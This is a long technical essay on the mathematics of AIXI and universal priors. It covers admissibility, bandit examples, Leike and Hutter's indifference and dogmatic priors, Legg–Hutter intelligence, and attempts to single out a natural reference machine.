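An agent that has reached step N does not know whether its world is about to end. Its current action decides the whole reward if the world ends now and makes no difference otherwise, because the reward will then depend on a later action. So the best choice is always to do what f prescribes. The probability that the world ends at step N, given that it has lasted that long, is 1/2, so each departure from f lowers expected reward by half a unit at that step. These worlds are computable for any f, because with finitely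 many actions and percepts there are only finitely many histories of length N, and a program can store the prescribed action for each.

A policy can therefore maximise expected reward under some prior however it behaves, even if it ignores its observations or does the reverse of whatever its evidence supports. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" priors have nearly the same effect as the prior above, for any computable policy, while giving positive weight to every computable environment. They therefore avoid the objection that the prior above is contrived because it gives zero weight to every environment outside the list.

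The complete class theorem is not trivial in this way in ordinary statistics, because its states are coarse. Each state, such as a particular value of an unknown mean, fixes the probability of every data set the statistician might see. A rule's risk in that state depends on how it responds to all of these data sets, so a bad response to one can raise its risk.

A medical example shows the effect of defining states more finely. A patient is either ill or healthy, and a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The doctor decides whether to treat, and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. A doctor who treats only after a positive result has an expected loss of 0.1 if the patient is ill and 0.2 if healthy. One who treats only after a negative result has expected losses of 0.9 and 0.8, so the first rule dominates the second.

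If each combination of health and test result counts as a separate state, there are four states. The perverse rule is wrong for ill patients with a positive test and healthy patients with a negative one, but it is right in the other two states, where the sensible rule is wrong, so neither rule dominates the other. The perverse rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives probability 1/2 to "ill with a negative test" and 1/2 to "healthy with a positive test". The patient and the test are the same as before, but the finer list of states leaves out the information that positive results are more common among the ill.

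The class of all computable environments is at least as rich as the list of four. It contains environments whose response to one history is unrelated to their response to any other, so success after one history need not be evidence about what will succeed after the next.

### A class in which admissibility excludes policies

Admissibility can again rule out some policies if the class links what the agent has seen to the rewards it will get. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", like those of slot machines, and each arm pays out with a fixed probability. Suppose there are two arms and two pulls. One arm pays 1 with an unknown probability θ and otherwise 0, and the other is known to pay 1 with probability 1/2. The agent pulls the unknown arm first, then chooses whether to stay with it or switch. The class contains one environment for each θ between 0 and 1,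 and rewards are not discounted.

Four policies do not randomise. All of them expect θ from the first pull, so they differ only in the second.

| After a success | After a failure | Expected second reward | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch | θ² + (1 − θ)/2 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| stay | stay | θ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| switch | switch | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| switch | stay | θ/2 + θ(1 − θ) | 0.14 | 0.54 |

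Subtracting the last row from the first gives

θ² + (1 − θ)/2 − θ/2 − θ(1 − θ) = 2θ² − 2θ + 1/2 = 2(θ − 1/2)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only when θ is 1/2. So staying after a success and switching after a failure dominates the reverse policy. The calculation uses no prior over θ, and no prior would make the reverse policy better.

Policies that randomise are just as easy to sort. Let p be the probability of staying after a success and q the probability of staying after a failure. The expected second reward is then

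1/2 + (θ − 1/2)(pθ + q(1 − θ))

Raising p and lowering q by the same amount d adds 2d(θ − 1/2)², which is again never negative. The agent can make this change whenever p is below 1 and q is above 0, so every such policy is inadmissible. One example is the policy of choosing the arm for the second pull by a fair coin flip, whatever happened on the first.

No other change helps for every θ. A change that helps for every θ must not lower pθ + q(1 − θ) when θ is above 1/2 or raise it when θ is below 1/2. Its effect on this expression at θ = 1/2 must therefore be zero, so the changes in p and q must be equal and opposite. So among policies that start with the unknown arm, exactly those with p = 1 or q = 0 are admissible.

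That is a real restriction, but it leaves the first three policies in the table, and the choice among them depends on the agent's beliefs about θ. If the agent thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, staying only after a success has an expected second reward of 7/12, compared with 1/2 for always staying or always switching. If the agent is certain that θ is 0.9, always staying is best.

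### One more environment

The verdict against the reverse policy depends on θ being the same for both pulls. Suppose instead that the unknown arm is a box with two tickets, one of which wins, and that each pull removes a ticket. The first pull wins with probability 1/2, and a second pull has the opposite result because only the other ticket is left. The other arm still wins with probability 1/2.

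With the box, the reverse policy does better than any other policy. After a win it switches, for an expected reward of 1/2, and after a loss it stays and is certain to get 1, so its expected reward from the second pull is 3/4. The policy that dominated it has an expected reward of only 1/4. The reverse policy is therefore admissible once the class includes the box.

Once the box is added to the class, every policy that starts with the unknown arm is admissible. The expected second reward from the box is 1/2 + (q − p)/4. The only change that helps for every θ is to raise p and lower q by the same amount d, and this lowers the expected second reward from the box by d/2. So adding one environment to an infinite class is enough to make admissibility vacuous for this choice. The box needs only a few states and isn't rigged against the agent. Raffles and card games often work the same way.

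How likely the box is makes no difference to this result, because dominance requires a policy to do at least as well in every environment of the class. A Bayesian does take the probability into account. Suppose the prior gives the box weight w and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over θ. The expected second reward is then

1/2 + (p − q) · ((1 − w)/12 − w/4)

The last factor is positive when w is below 1/4 and negative when w is above it. Below 1/4, the agent should stay after a success and switch after a failure, and above 1/4 it should do the reverse. Someone who gives the box a one-in-a-million probability has a good reason to reject the reverse policy, but that reason is their prior. Once the class includes the box, admissibility no longer rules the reverse policy out.

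### When no predictor is admissible

A different way of scoring can produce the opposite failure, in which no predictor is admissible. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) studies predictors that assign probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence generated by an unknown source from a given class. A predictor's loss is its expected logarithmic loss in excess of that of a predictor that knows the source, averaged per symbol in the limit as the sequence grows. The minimax loss is the lowest worst-case loss that any predictor can achieve over the class. Ryabko shows that if the minimax loss is above zero, no predictor is admissible.

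The proof improves any given predictor ρ by mixing in one more source. Since V is positive, ρ has a positive loss on some source μ in the class. Let ρ′ be the equal mixture of ρ and μ. It gives every sequence at least half the probability that μ gives it, and at least half the probability that ρ gives it. On data from μ, the total excess loss of ρ′ is therefore at most one bit, so its average excess loss falls to zero. On any other source, ρ′ loses at most one bit more than ρ in total, which adds nothing to the average in the limit. So ρ′ is better than ρ on μ and no worse on any other source.

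Suppose the class contains every infinite binary sequence, each treated as a source that produces it with certainty. A forecaster who always gives both symbols probability 1/2 loses exactly one bit per symbol. No predictor can guarantee less, because for any predictor there is a sequence that always continues with a symbol the predictor gave probability at most 1/2. But an equal mixture of the coin-flip forecast and a forecast of zeros forever is better. On the sequence of all zeros, its total loss is less than one bit. On any other sequence, once a 1 has appeared, its total loss after n symbols is n + 1 bits, which still averages one bit per symbol in the long run. The forecaster could then add the sequence of all ones, then the alternating sequence, and so on without end.

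Still, Ryabko proves that for any class of sources, the Bayes rules with priors on at most countably many sources form an essentially complete class. But if V is above zero, there is no smallest essentially complete class, because after any one predictor is removed, another at least as good remains. So a statistician has reason to use a mixture, but this standard gives no reason to choose a particular one.

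If V is zero, the admissible predictors are exactly those whose average loss tends to zero on every source. This excludes some predictors that ordinary admissibility allows, such as the constant forecast of 0.3 for the coin with two possible biases. Under Ryabko's measure, this forecast is dominated by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. But a forecaster who announces 1/2 for the first million flips and then uses Laplace's rule is also admissible, because a finite delay doesn't change the limit of the average loss.

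Ryabko's way of improving a predictor does not carry over to agents in general. A predictor loses little by mixing because each new symbol is evidence about every source in the mixture. An agent that flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies gets the average of their values, and it never sees the reward that the policy it didn't choose would have received. If one policy leads into a trap and the other doesn't, the agent ends up in the trap with probability one half, however long it runs.

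### Restricting the class or weighting it

Which policies admissibility excludes depends on which environments the class contains. In a class with a single environment, only the optimal policies are admissible. In the bandit class, only the policies with p = 1 or q = 0 are admissible, and in the class of all finite-state environments, every policy is. But a smaller class does not always exclude more policies. If the unknown arm is certain to pay with probability 1/2, all policies tie, so all are admissible. Allowing other values of θ makes the reverse policy inadmissible, and allowing the ticket box makes it admissible again. A restriction helps only if it removes the environments that make bad policies admissible and keeps some in which those policies do worse.

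So someone who uses admissibility to reject a policy has to defend the class of environments. Sometimes this is easy. The designer of a slot machine may know that its odds never change, which is enough to reject the reverse policy without any opinion about θ. For a general agent, leaving an environment out has the same effect as giving it a prior weight of zero, which is a stronger commitment than giving it a small weight.

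Hutter had already looked for a more demanding condition in 2002, because a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if no rival's total gains over it exceed that rival's total losses, with each environment weighted by its prior weight w. AIXI meets this condition. If a rival does worse than AIXI only in environment λ, its gain in any other environment η is at most w(λ)/w(η) times that loss. Under the universal prior, a rival that loses 0.01 of value in λ can gain at most 0.08 in an environment whose shortest program is three bits longer than λ's, and at most 0.00125 in one whose shortest program is three bits shorter.

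This condition does exclude policies, but it is equivalent to Bayes-optimality. The weighted sum of the differences in value between AIXI and a rival equals the difference between their values in the mixture, so requiring that sum never to be negative means requiring AIXI to have the highest value in the mixture. Leike notes that balanced Pareto optimality, Bayes-optimality and maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence coincide. The ratio w(λ)/w(η), which determines how gains in one environment are weighed against losses in the other, comes from the lengths of two programs, and changing the reference machine can reverse which program is shorter.

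## How far a choice of prior can move a Bayesian agent

AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on its reference machine. For every computable policy, even one that always does nothing, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so.

### Why a bad prior costs an agent more than a predictor

A badly chosen machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, so the extra loss per symbol tends to zero as the sequence grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore considers the choice of machine a problem only for short sequences. For any short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts whatever continuation one likes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes that a cruder prior, which gives a program of length ℓ the weight 3^(−ℓ),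 is enough if predictions only need to become accurate eventually.

For an agent, the invariance theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose AIXI uses machine U′ and we score it with the weights from machine U. Let c₁ be the length of an interpreter for U′ on U, and c₂ the length of an interpreter for U on U′. Every weight under U is at least 2^(−c₁) times the weight under U′, and every weight under U′ is at least 2^(−c₂) times the weight under U. It follows that

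AIXI's score ≥ 2^(−c₁−c₂) × the best possible score

If the interpreters are 10 bits long in each direction, AIXI is guaranteed only about a millionth of the best score. Experience need not raise this bound, because the agent may never take the actions that would correct its prior. AIXI could score far above the bound, but Leike and Hutter's constructions show that it can also do almost as badly as any policy can.

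### The indifference prior

The simpler construction removes every reason to prefer one action to another. Assume that the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from a universal machine U and define a new machine U′, whose programs all begin with a key of m bits. At every step where the key has a 1, U′ flips the agent's action. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the altered actions:

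U′(s p, a) = U(p, a ⊕ s)

Here s is the key, p is the rest of the program, a is the sequence of actions, and ⊕ flips the actions wherever s has a 1.

Each program for U now has 2^m versions, one for each key, all with the same length and so the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the keys turn its actions into every possible sequence exactly once. The probability of any series of percepts therefore doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

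Suppose an agent lives for two steps in an environment that pays 1 whenever it chooses action 1. A random two-bit key determines whether the rewarded action is switched at each step. The key 00 leaves the environment unchanged, 01 rewards action 1 and then action 0, 10 rewards 0 and then 1, and 11 rewards 0 both times. Any pair of actions earns 2 under one key, 1 under two keys and 0 under the remaining key. The first reward reveals the first bit of the key, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so what the agent has learned doesn't help it choose its second action. The one-time pad uses a random key in the same way to make a message unreadable.

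Under this prior every policy is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The result extends to any finite number of actions if the key shifts them in a cycle instead of flipping them. With geometric discounting and no fixed lifetime, the result holds approximately, because the first m rewards don't depend on the agent's actions. The values of any two policies therefore differ by at most γ^m, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and m = 459.

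Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and someone has to design it for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than that, the theorem no longer applies. They also point out that predictors have a similar problem, since the error bound for Solomonoff's method guarantees nothing about the first m symbols if the sequence's shortest program is longer than m bits. But a predictor that continues past this point recovers.

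All agents can also tie under a prior that was not designed to be perverse. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* considers finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments with the same number of states get the same weight, every agent has the same average score, because the past gives no information about the future. Weighting environments equally therefore does not avoid the need to choose a prior.

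### The dogmatic prior

The indifference prior allows AIXI to act badly but doesn't force it to. The dogmatic prior makes one chosen policy the only optimal one, and it does so even if the agent's lifetime isn't finite.

Choose a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a small threshold ε. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent obeys π. From the agent's first disobedient action onwards, ν pays 0 forever. A program can compute π and approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments. The new mixture is

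ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment keeps a positive weight through the second term, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. (The weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows.)

Now consider any history h in which the agent has always obeyed. By Bayes's rule, the posterior weight on ν is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

because ν(h) and ξ(h) are equal and cancel. With ε = 0.01, the weight is 1/1.01, or about 0.990, after one step and after a million. No percept that the agent can receive while obeying counts as evidence against ν, since ξ gave it the same probability.

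The agent then compares two options. If it obeys, it expects the value that π has under ξ from that point on, because ν and ξ agree about obedience. If it deviates, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 otherwise, for an expected value of at most

0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099

So the agent follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In the earlier two-action example, suppose that π always takes the familiar action, which gives a reward of 0.5. After enough of these rewards, the agent expects about 0.5 from continuing. It would expect less than 0.01 from trying the other action, even if ξ assigned probability 1 to that action giving a reward of 1.

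The agent could test ν with a single disobedient action. If it then received any percept other than the predicted zero reward, its posterior weight on ν would drop to zero, and it would from then on act exactly like AIXI with the original mixture. But the agent is 99% confident that disobeying would lose it all future reward, so by its own prior it is right to refuse.

In his thesis, Leike reworked the proof to also cover classes that don't contain the mixture. He pairs each ordinary environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The twins get a share 1 − ε of the total weight. As the agent learns which environments fit its observations, weight moves from one pair to another, but never from a twin to its ordinary counterpart. The agent can therefore learn a great deal about the world and predict its rewards accurately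 without becoming any more willing to disobey.

Lowering the threshold ε makes the agent follow less rewarding policies too. Every policy has a positive expected value under ξ after every history, because ξ assigns some weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever. There are finitely many histories of up to k steps, so some ε lies below the expected value of π after all of them, and AIXI then follows π for at least k steps. If k is large enough, discounting makes later rewards negligible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can match the value of any computable policy as closely as one likes, in every environment, even an uncomputable one. If the agent's lifetime is finite, a suitable prior can make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, computable or not, because only a finite table of actions matters.

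### How far the altered machines are from ordinary ones

One way to try to exclude these priors is to accept only machines that a short interpreter can translate to and from some ordinary machine U. Leike tested this idea on the machines behind both priors and on another he designed against AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI.

AIXItl runs a program only if it has a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the program never overestimates its own future reward. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in that system while it runs other programs, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine gives the same outputs as U and defines the same prior. Only the description of the machine is different. But proving anything about a program's value on this machine would require proving that the system is consistent,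 and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore accepts no program and never acts.

Leike gives these upper bounds on the length of the interpreters, in bits:

| Construction | To run the altered machine on U | To run U on the altered machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
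| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(formal system) + constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference prior requires 1,000 extra bits to run U on the altered machine, so a limit on the length of interpreters could easily exclude it. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.6, so any program for U runs on the altered machine with 7 extra bits. Lowering ε to one in a billion raises this to 30 bits.

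The interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy and the threshold. These are short if the policy is "always do nothing" and the threshold is a round number. A limit on interpreter length would therefore exclude obedience to a complicated policy more easily than obedience to a simple one. It would also require a choice of U, so Leike and Hutter think it moves the problem rather than solving it.

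### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed their measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to formalise the idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average value over computable environments, with universal weights. The original version avoids discounting by including only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike and Hutter instead discount rewards and include the larger class of lower semicomputable environments.

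*Universal Intelligence* illustrates the role of the weights with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" The player receives the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No", but the questioner shoots the player for saying "Yes" to the thirteenth note. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the most intelligent answer, since the player had every reason to expect another $10. This judgement holds only if the game without the gun has the greater weight. On a machine where the game with the gun had a much shorter program, "No" would be the more intelligent answer.

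Legg and Hutter described their measure of intelligence as unbiased because it is based on computation rather than a particular culture or species. They acknowledged that the choice of reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Hibbard showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any environment μ, he constructed a machine on which the program "1" produces μ and the programs for all other environments start with n + 1 zeros. The weight of μ is then 1/2. With n = 7, all the other environments together weigh at most 1/256, so an agent's score is half its value in μ, to within 0.004. *Universal Intelligence* ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue can only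 play chess, which has a long program and therefore little weight. Hibbard's machine reverses this ranking if μ is chess.

Hibbard also questioned whether short programs should get more weight at all. He argued that shorter programs are better as hypotheses, but that an intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer ones are harder. *Universal Intelligence* contains a partial reply, which is that a complex environment need not be difficult, since it may give the full reward whatever the agent does, and that the weights are meant to favour agents that use Occam's razor. Both positions are compatible with scoring agents by a weighted average, since any positive weights with a finite sum will work.

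Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior to show that an agent that is Bayes-optimal under one universal prior can have nearly the minimum intelligence under another. The lowest score belongs to a twin of AIXI that minimises expected reward. A computable policy can score almost as low by memorising the twin's first k actions, and AIXI follows this policy if it has the corresponding dogmatic prior.

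The reverse construction keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. Let ν be an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure gives ν weight 0.99 and the original mixture ξ weight 0.01, AIXI's first action alone limits its score to at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

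Any computable policy can also come close to the top. Suppose that doing nothing has a score of 0.3 under ξ, and we use Leike's version of the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. Doing nothing still scores 0.3. Any other policy gets at most 0.3 in the twin environments, which have 99% of the weight, and at most 1 in the rest, so its score is at most

0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307

Doing nothing earns no more under the new prior than before, but it is now within 0.007 of the maximum because the prior lowers the scores of other policies.

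These results also apply to balanced Pareto optimality, because a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score. Under the measure that punishes AIXI's first action, every policy with a different first action has weighted gains over AIXI that exceed its weighted losses by at least 0.98. Under the dogmatic weights, no policy has a net gain of more than 0.007 over doing nothing. Hutter had written that he expected AIXI "to be universally optimal", but Leike considers this claim seriously in doubt.

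### When the prior loses its hold

AIXI is guaranteed to obey only while the reward it expects from obeying is greater than ε. If ε is 0.01, an agent at or below that threshold expects little from obeying, so it may try an untried action. An operator could try to free such an agent by withholding reward until its expected reward falls that low. If ε is one in a billion, an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep the agent obedient.

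The agent's horizon also matters. Leike and Hutter consider the task of predicting a binary sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is less than random guessing but far above the threshold, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior makes the same mistakes. If its horizon is only one step, however, AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction, because it ignores the rewards it could earn by obeying later. Once it has learned the sequence well enough to give the policy's next guess less than about a 1% chance of being right, it does better by making the opposite guess, and the reward that follows disproves the threat.

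Restricting the prior to certain classes of environments also limits the harm a bad choice can do. *Universal Intelligence* cites a theorem of Hutter's as proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems. Leike calls the original statement of this theorem a source of great confusion. The theorem applies to Bayesian agents whose priors cover only suitable environments, such as Markov decision processes in which no state ever becomes permanently unreachable, and it also requires the agent's horizon to keep growing. A universal prior also covers environments with permanent punishments. Under a dogmatic version of it, AIXI can stay forever on any bandit arm with a positive average reward, even if the true environment is an ordinary bandit problem. Extra exploration can weaken the influence of such a prior, but it has its own risks.

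All of these priors were designed to make the agent fail, so they do not show that AIXI would behave badly on a machine chosen for other reasons. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but there is no agreed definition that would exclude them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a little evidence about ordinary machines. It turned the measure into a practical test by drawing random programs from a simple universal machine based on BF, a minimal programming language. A range of minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. The paper presents this as a single data point and calls dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. The changes tested sensitivity to ordinary design decisions, but none of them built a policy and a punishment into the machine, which is enough to produce a dogmatic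 prior.

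## Attempts to single out one prior as the right one

A defender of AIXI can reply to the dogmatic prior objection that nobody would choose the machine behind that prior. To base a claim of optimality on this reply, they need a principle that picks out the right machine, or at least excludes the bad ones. Andrey Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could make this choice non-arbitrarily. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes his guess that reasonable programming languages would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but even 200 bits change a prior weight by a factor of about 10^60.

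### Stricter definitions and averages

Bauwens and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's stricter definition of a universal machine doesn't narrow the choice of complexity function. Kolmogorov required only that a universal machine's shortest descriptions exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff also required that it run any other machine's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix. Some machines meet only Kolmogorov's requirement, such as one that accepts only programs of even length, but each has the same complexity function as some machine that meets both. For large enough d, no shortest description on the original machine begins with d zeros, because a shorter string could describe the same object. One can therefore reserve programs that begin with d zeros for running an ordinary universal machine, without changing the length of any shortest description. Bauwens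 and colleagues prove a similar result for the type of complexity that defines the universal prior.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't narrow the choice either, unless someone specifies the weights. Young proves that a weighted average of Solomonoff priors, with positive weight on every universal machine, is itself a Solomonoff prior for some machine, and that every Solomonoff prior is such an average.

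### Weighting machines by how easily they emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive these weights from the machines themselves. The probability of a string can depend heavily on which universal machine is used. For example, if s is a string of a million coin flips, an ordinary universal machine U almost certainly has no short program for s, so a random program prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). But another machine B could print s if its program is 0, and run the rest of the program on U if the program starts with 1. B is also universal, but a random program makes it print s more than half the time.

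B can emulate U with one extra bit, while U needs about a million bits to emulate B. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general, and that a random walk between machines could turn this difficulty into weights. Each step of the walk feeds a universal machine one random bit and treats what remains as a new machine that reads the rest of the input. For example, B turns into U after reading a 1. If only one of the two possible bits leaves a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. A machine's weight would be the long-run share of time the walk spends at it. The walk would leave B at once and hardly ever return, so B would get little weight.

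For this to work, the walk needs a stationary distribution, a set of weights that add up to 1 and that a further step of the walk leaves unchanged. Müller proves that none exists on the set of all universal machines. He constructs an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). Each M_i is universal, because a program can begin with i zeros. But the walk leaves the series with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the probability that it never leaves is

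1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289

The walk may drift along the series forever and never return to M₁. A stationary distribution would guarantee that return, so none exists, and the walk's long-run share of time at any given machine is zero.

Müller also uses symmetry to prove that no stationary distribution exists. If we rename the outputs of every machine by the same computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping all zeros and ones, the renamed machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a machine and its renamed version equal weight. But each universal machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1.

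Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, whenever a chosen string occurs in the input, the machine restarts as a chosen universal machine. With a two-bit string, a single machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on the initial choices. Renaming the outputs also gives another set with its own stationary distribution, so no set is uniquely natural.

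Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because someone has to encode the objects of interest as strings, and any two encodings differ by a renaming. His theorems cover only his random walk, and the wider conclusion assumes that no encoding is better than another. Anyone who rejects this assumption has to defend a particular encoding of camera images and motor commands instead of a particular machine.

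### Staying close to a reference machine

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows how much the prior could still vary if the interpreters to and from a reference machine were limited in length. If program lengths on two machines never differ by more than c bits, an environment's normalised weight changes by a factor of at most 4^c. The environment's own program contributes a factor of up to 2^c, and the total by which all the weights are divided contributes another factor of up to 2^c. For c = 10, the weight could change by a factor of up to about a million.

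In the earlier two-action example, the agent tries the new action if the shortest program for ν₁ is at most three bits longer than the one for ν₂. Suppose we accept every machine on which program lengths are within one bit of those on the reference machine. The difference between the two lengths can then shift by up to two bits. If ν₁'s program is at most one bit longer on the reference machine, the agent tries the new action on every accepted machine. If it is at least six bits longer, the agent never does. If it is two to five bits longer, the agent's choice may depend on which accepted machine is used.

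So a limit on interpreters can settle some decisions, but only relative to the reference machine. If that machine has a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the agent on any accepted machine still obeys the dogma whenever it expects more than about 0.04 from doing so.

*Universal Intelligence* suggests choosing the reference machine by limiting its number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions taking the universal machine with the fewest states. But Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, so choosing the fewest states leaves many candidates. A small table of instructions also doesn't make a machine's short programs any more likely to describe the agent's surroundings.

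*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write descriptions in their preferred languages and count the interpreter as part of each description. Agreement would make results comparable, as agreement on the metre does for measurements, but it wouldn't show that the agreed prior is a good guide to action.

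*Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids choosing a prior by keeping only predictions that hold for every universal machine. This approach is reasonable for a theory of long-run prediction, but it leaves very little for a theory of action. For any computable policy and any finite number of steps, there is a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy for that many steps.

### Symmetry between rewards and between actions

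Leike and Hutter call it natural to choose a "symmetric" universal prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores 1/2. They trace the idea to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One way to build such a prior is to pair each environment with another of equal weight that replaces every reward r with 1 − r. A random policy ignores its rewards, so it behaves the same way in both environments, and its two values average 1/2 if neither ends early.

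The same is true of any policy that ignores rewards, including one that repeats a single action forever. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves the corresponding result for a scale that includes punishments, where all such policies score 0. On that scale, if an agent is changed to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, its score is negated.

Symmetry of this kind fixes the midpoint of the scale but does little to restrict the prior. Any prior becomes symmetric if each environment shares its weight equally with its twin, and a symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. For example, a prior could put 49.5% of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0.9 for action A until the agent first does something else, and then 0 forever. Another 49.5% would go to its twin, which gives 0.1 for A until the agent does something else, and then 1 forever. The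 remaining 1% would go to a symmetric universal mixture.

With γ = 0.9, the agent starts with A because it can see the first reward and then decide whether to continue. It expects about 0.9 from this, compared with about 0.5 from any other first action. A first reward of 0.9 rules out the twin, and the threatening environment then has a posterior weight of at least 0.98. As long as A keeps giving a reward of 0.9, the agent never tries another action, even if one would give a reward of 1.

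Symmetry between actions can instead leave the agent with no reason to prefer one action over another. In Kosoy's trap example, swapping the names of the two actions turns each environment into the other. A prior that doesn't depend on the names must weight the two environments equally, so both first actions have the same expected value. The indifference prior extends this symmetry to every step, so all policies rank equally under it.

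### Convergence and computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's prediction method often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors give positive probability to the same possibilities, and a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions converge, with probability 1 according to either prior. But *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) notes that for any two universal priors there are individual sequences on which their predictions never converge.

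One objection is that no program can compute these priors. The usual reply is that people and machines can use computable approximations. This reply conflicts with the first reply, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

The conflict follows from a diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it. If the predictor is Laplace's rule, and the program adds a 0 whenever the two bits are equally likely, the first bit is 0 because the rule starts at 1/2. The rule then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings the rule back to 1/2. The sequence continues as 010101…, and the rule never gives the correct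 next bit a probability above 1/2.

After ten alternating bits, a computable predictor that mixes Laplace's rule equally with the hypothesis that the bits alternate gives the correct eleventh bit a probability above 0.999, while Laplace's rule still gives it 1/2. More data from this sequence will never bring their predictions into agreement. Serious approximations to a universal prior detect far more patterns, but each must fail to predict some computable sequence. Two of them may fail on different sequences, even if they approximate the same prior by different methods.

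Accepting only approximations that miss the same sequences would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the appeal of a universal prior was that it ruled out none. It is also hard to see how a physical agent could hold an uncomputable prior if it can only represent and act on what it can compute. This is a problem for a defender who might say that the uncomputable prior expresses their real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Sterkenburg adds that even the approximation of a universal predictor may get worse before it gets better, so someone has to decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the diagonal argument applies to the result.

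A defender can therefore appeal to convergence or to computability, but not to both at once.

### Every prior is a simplicity prior for some code

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that the principle of giving simpler hypotheses more weight excludes nothing unless a particular machine is chosen to measure simplicity. On a finite class of hypotheses, every prior with positive weights is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some prefix-free code, which is a code that gives each hypothesis a string of bits so that no string is the beginning of another.

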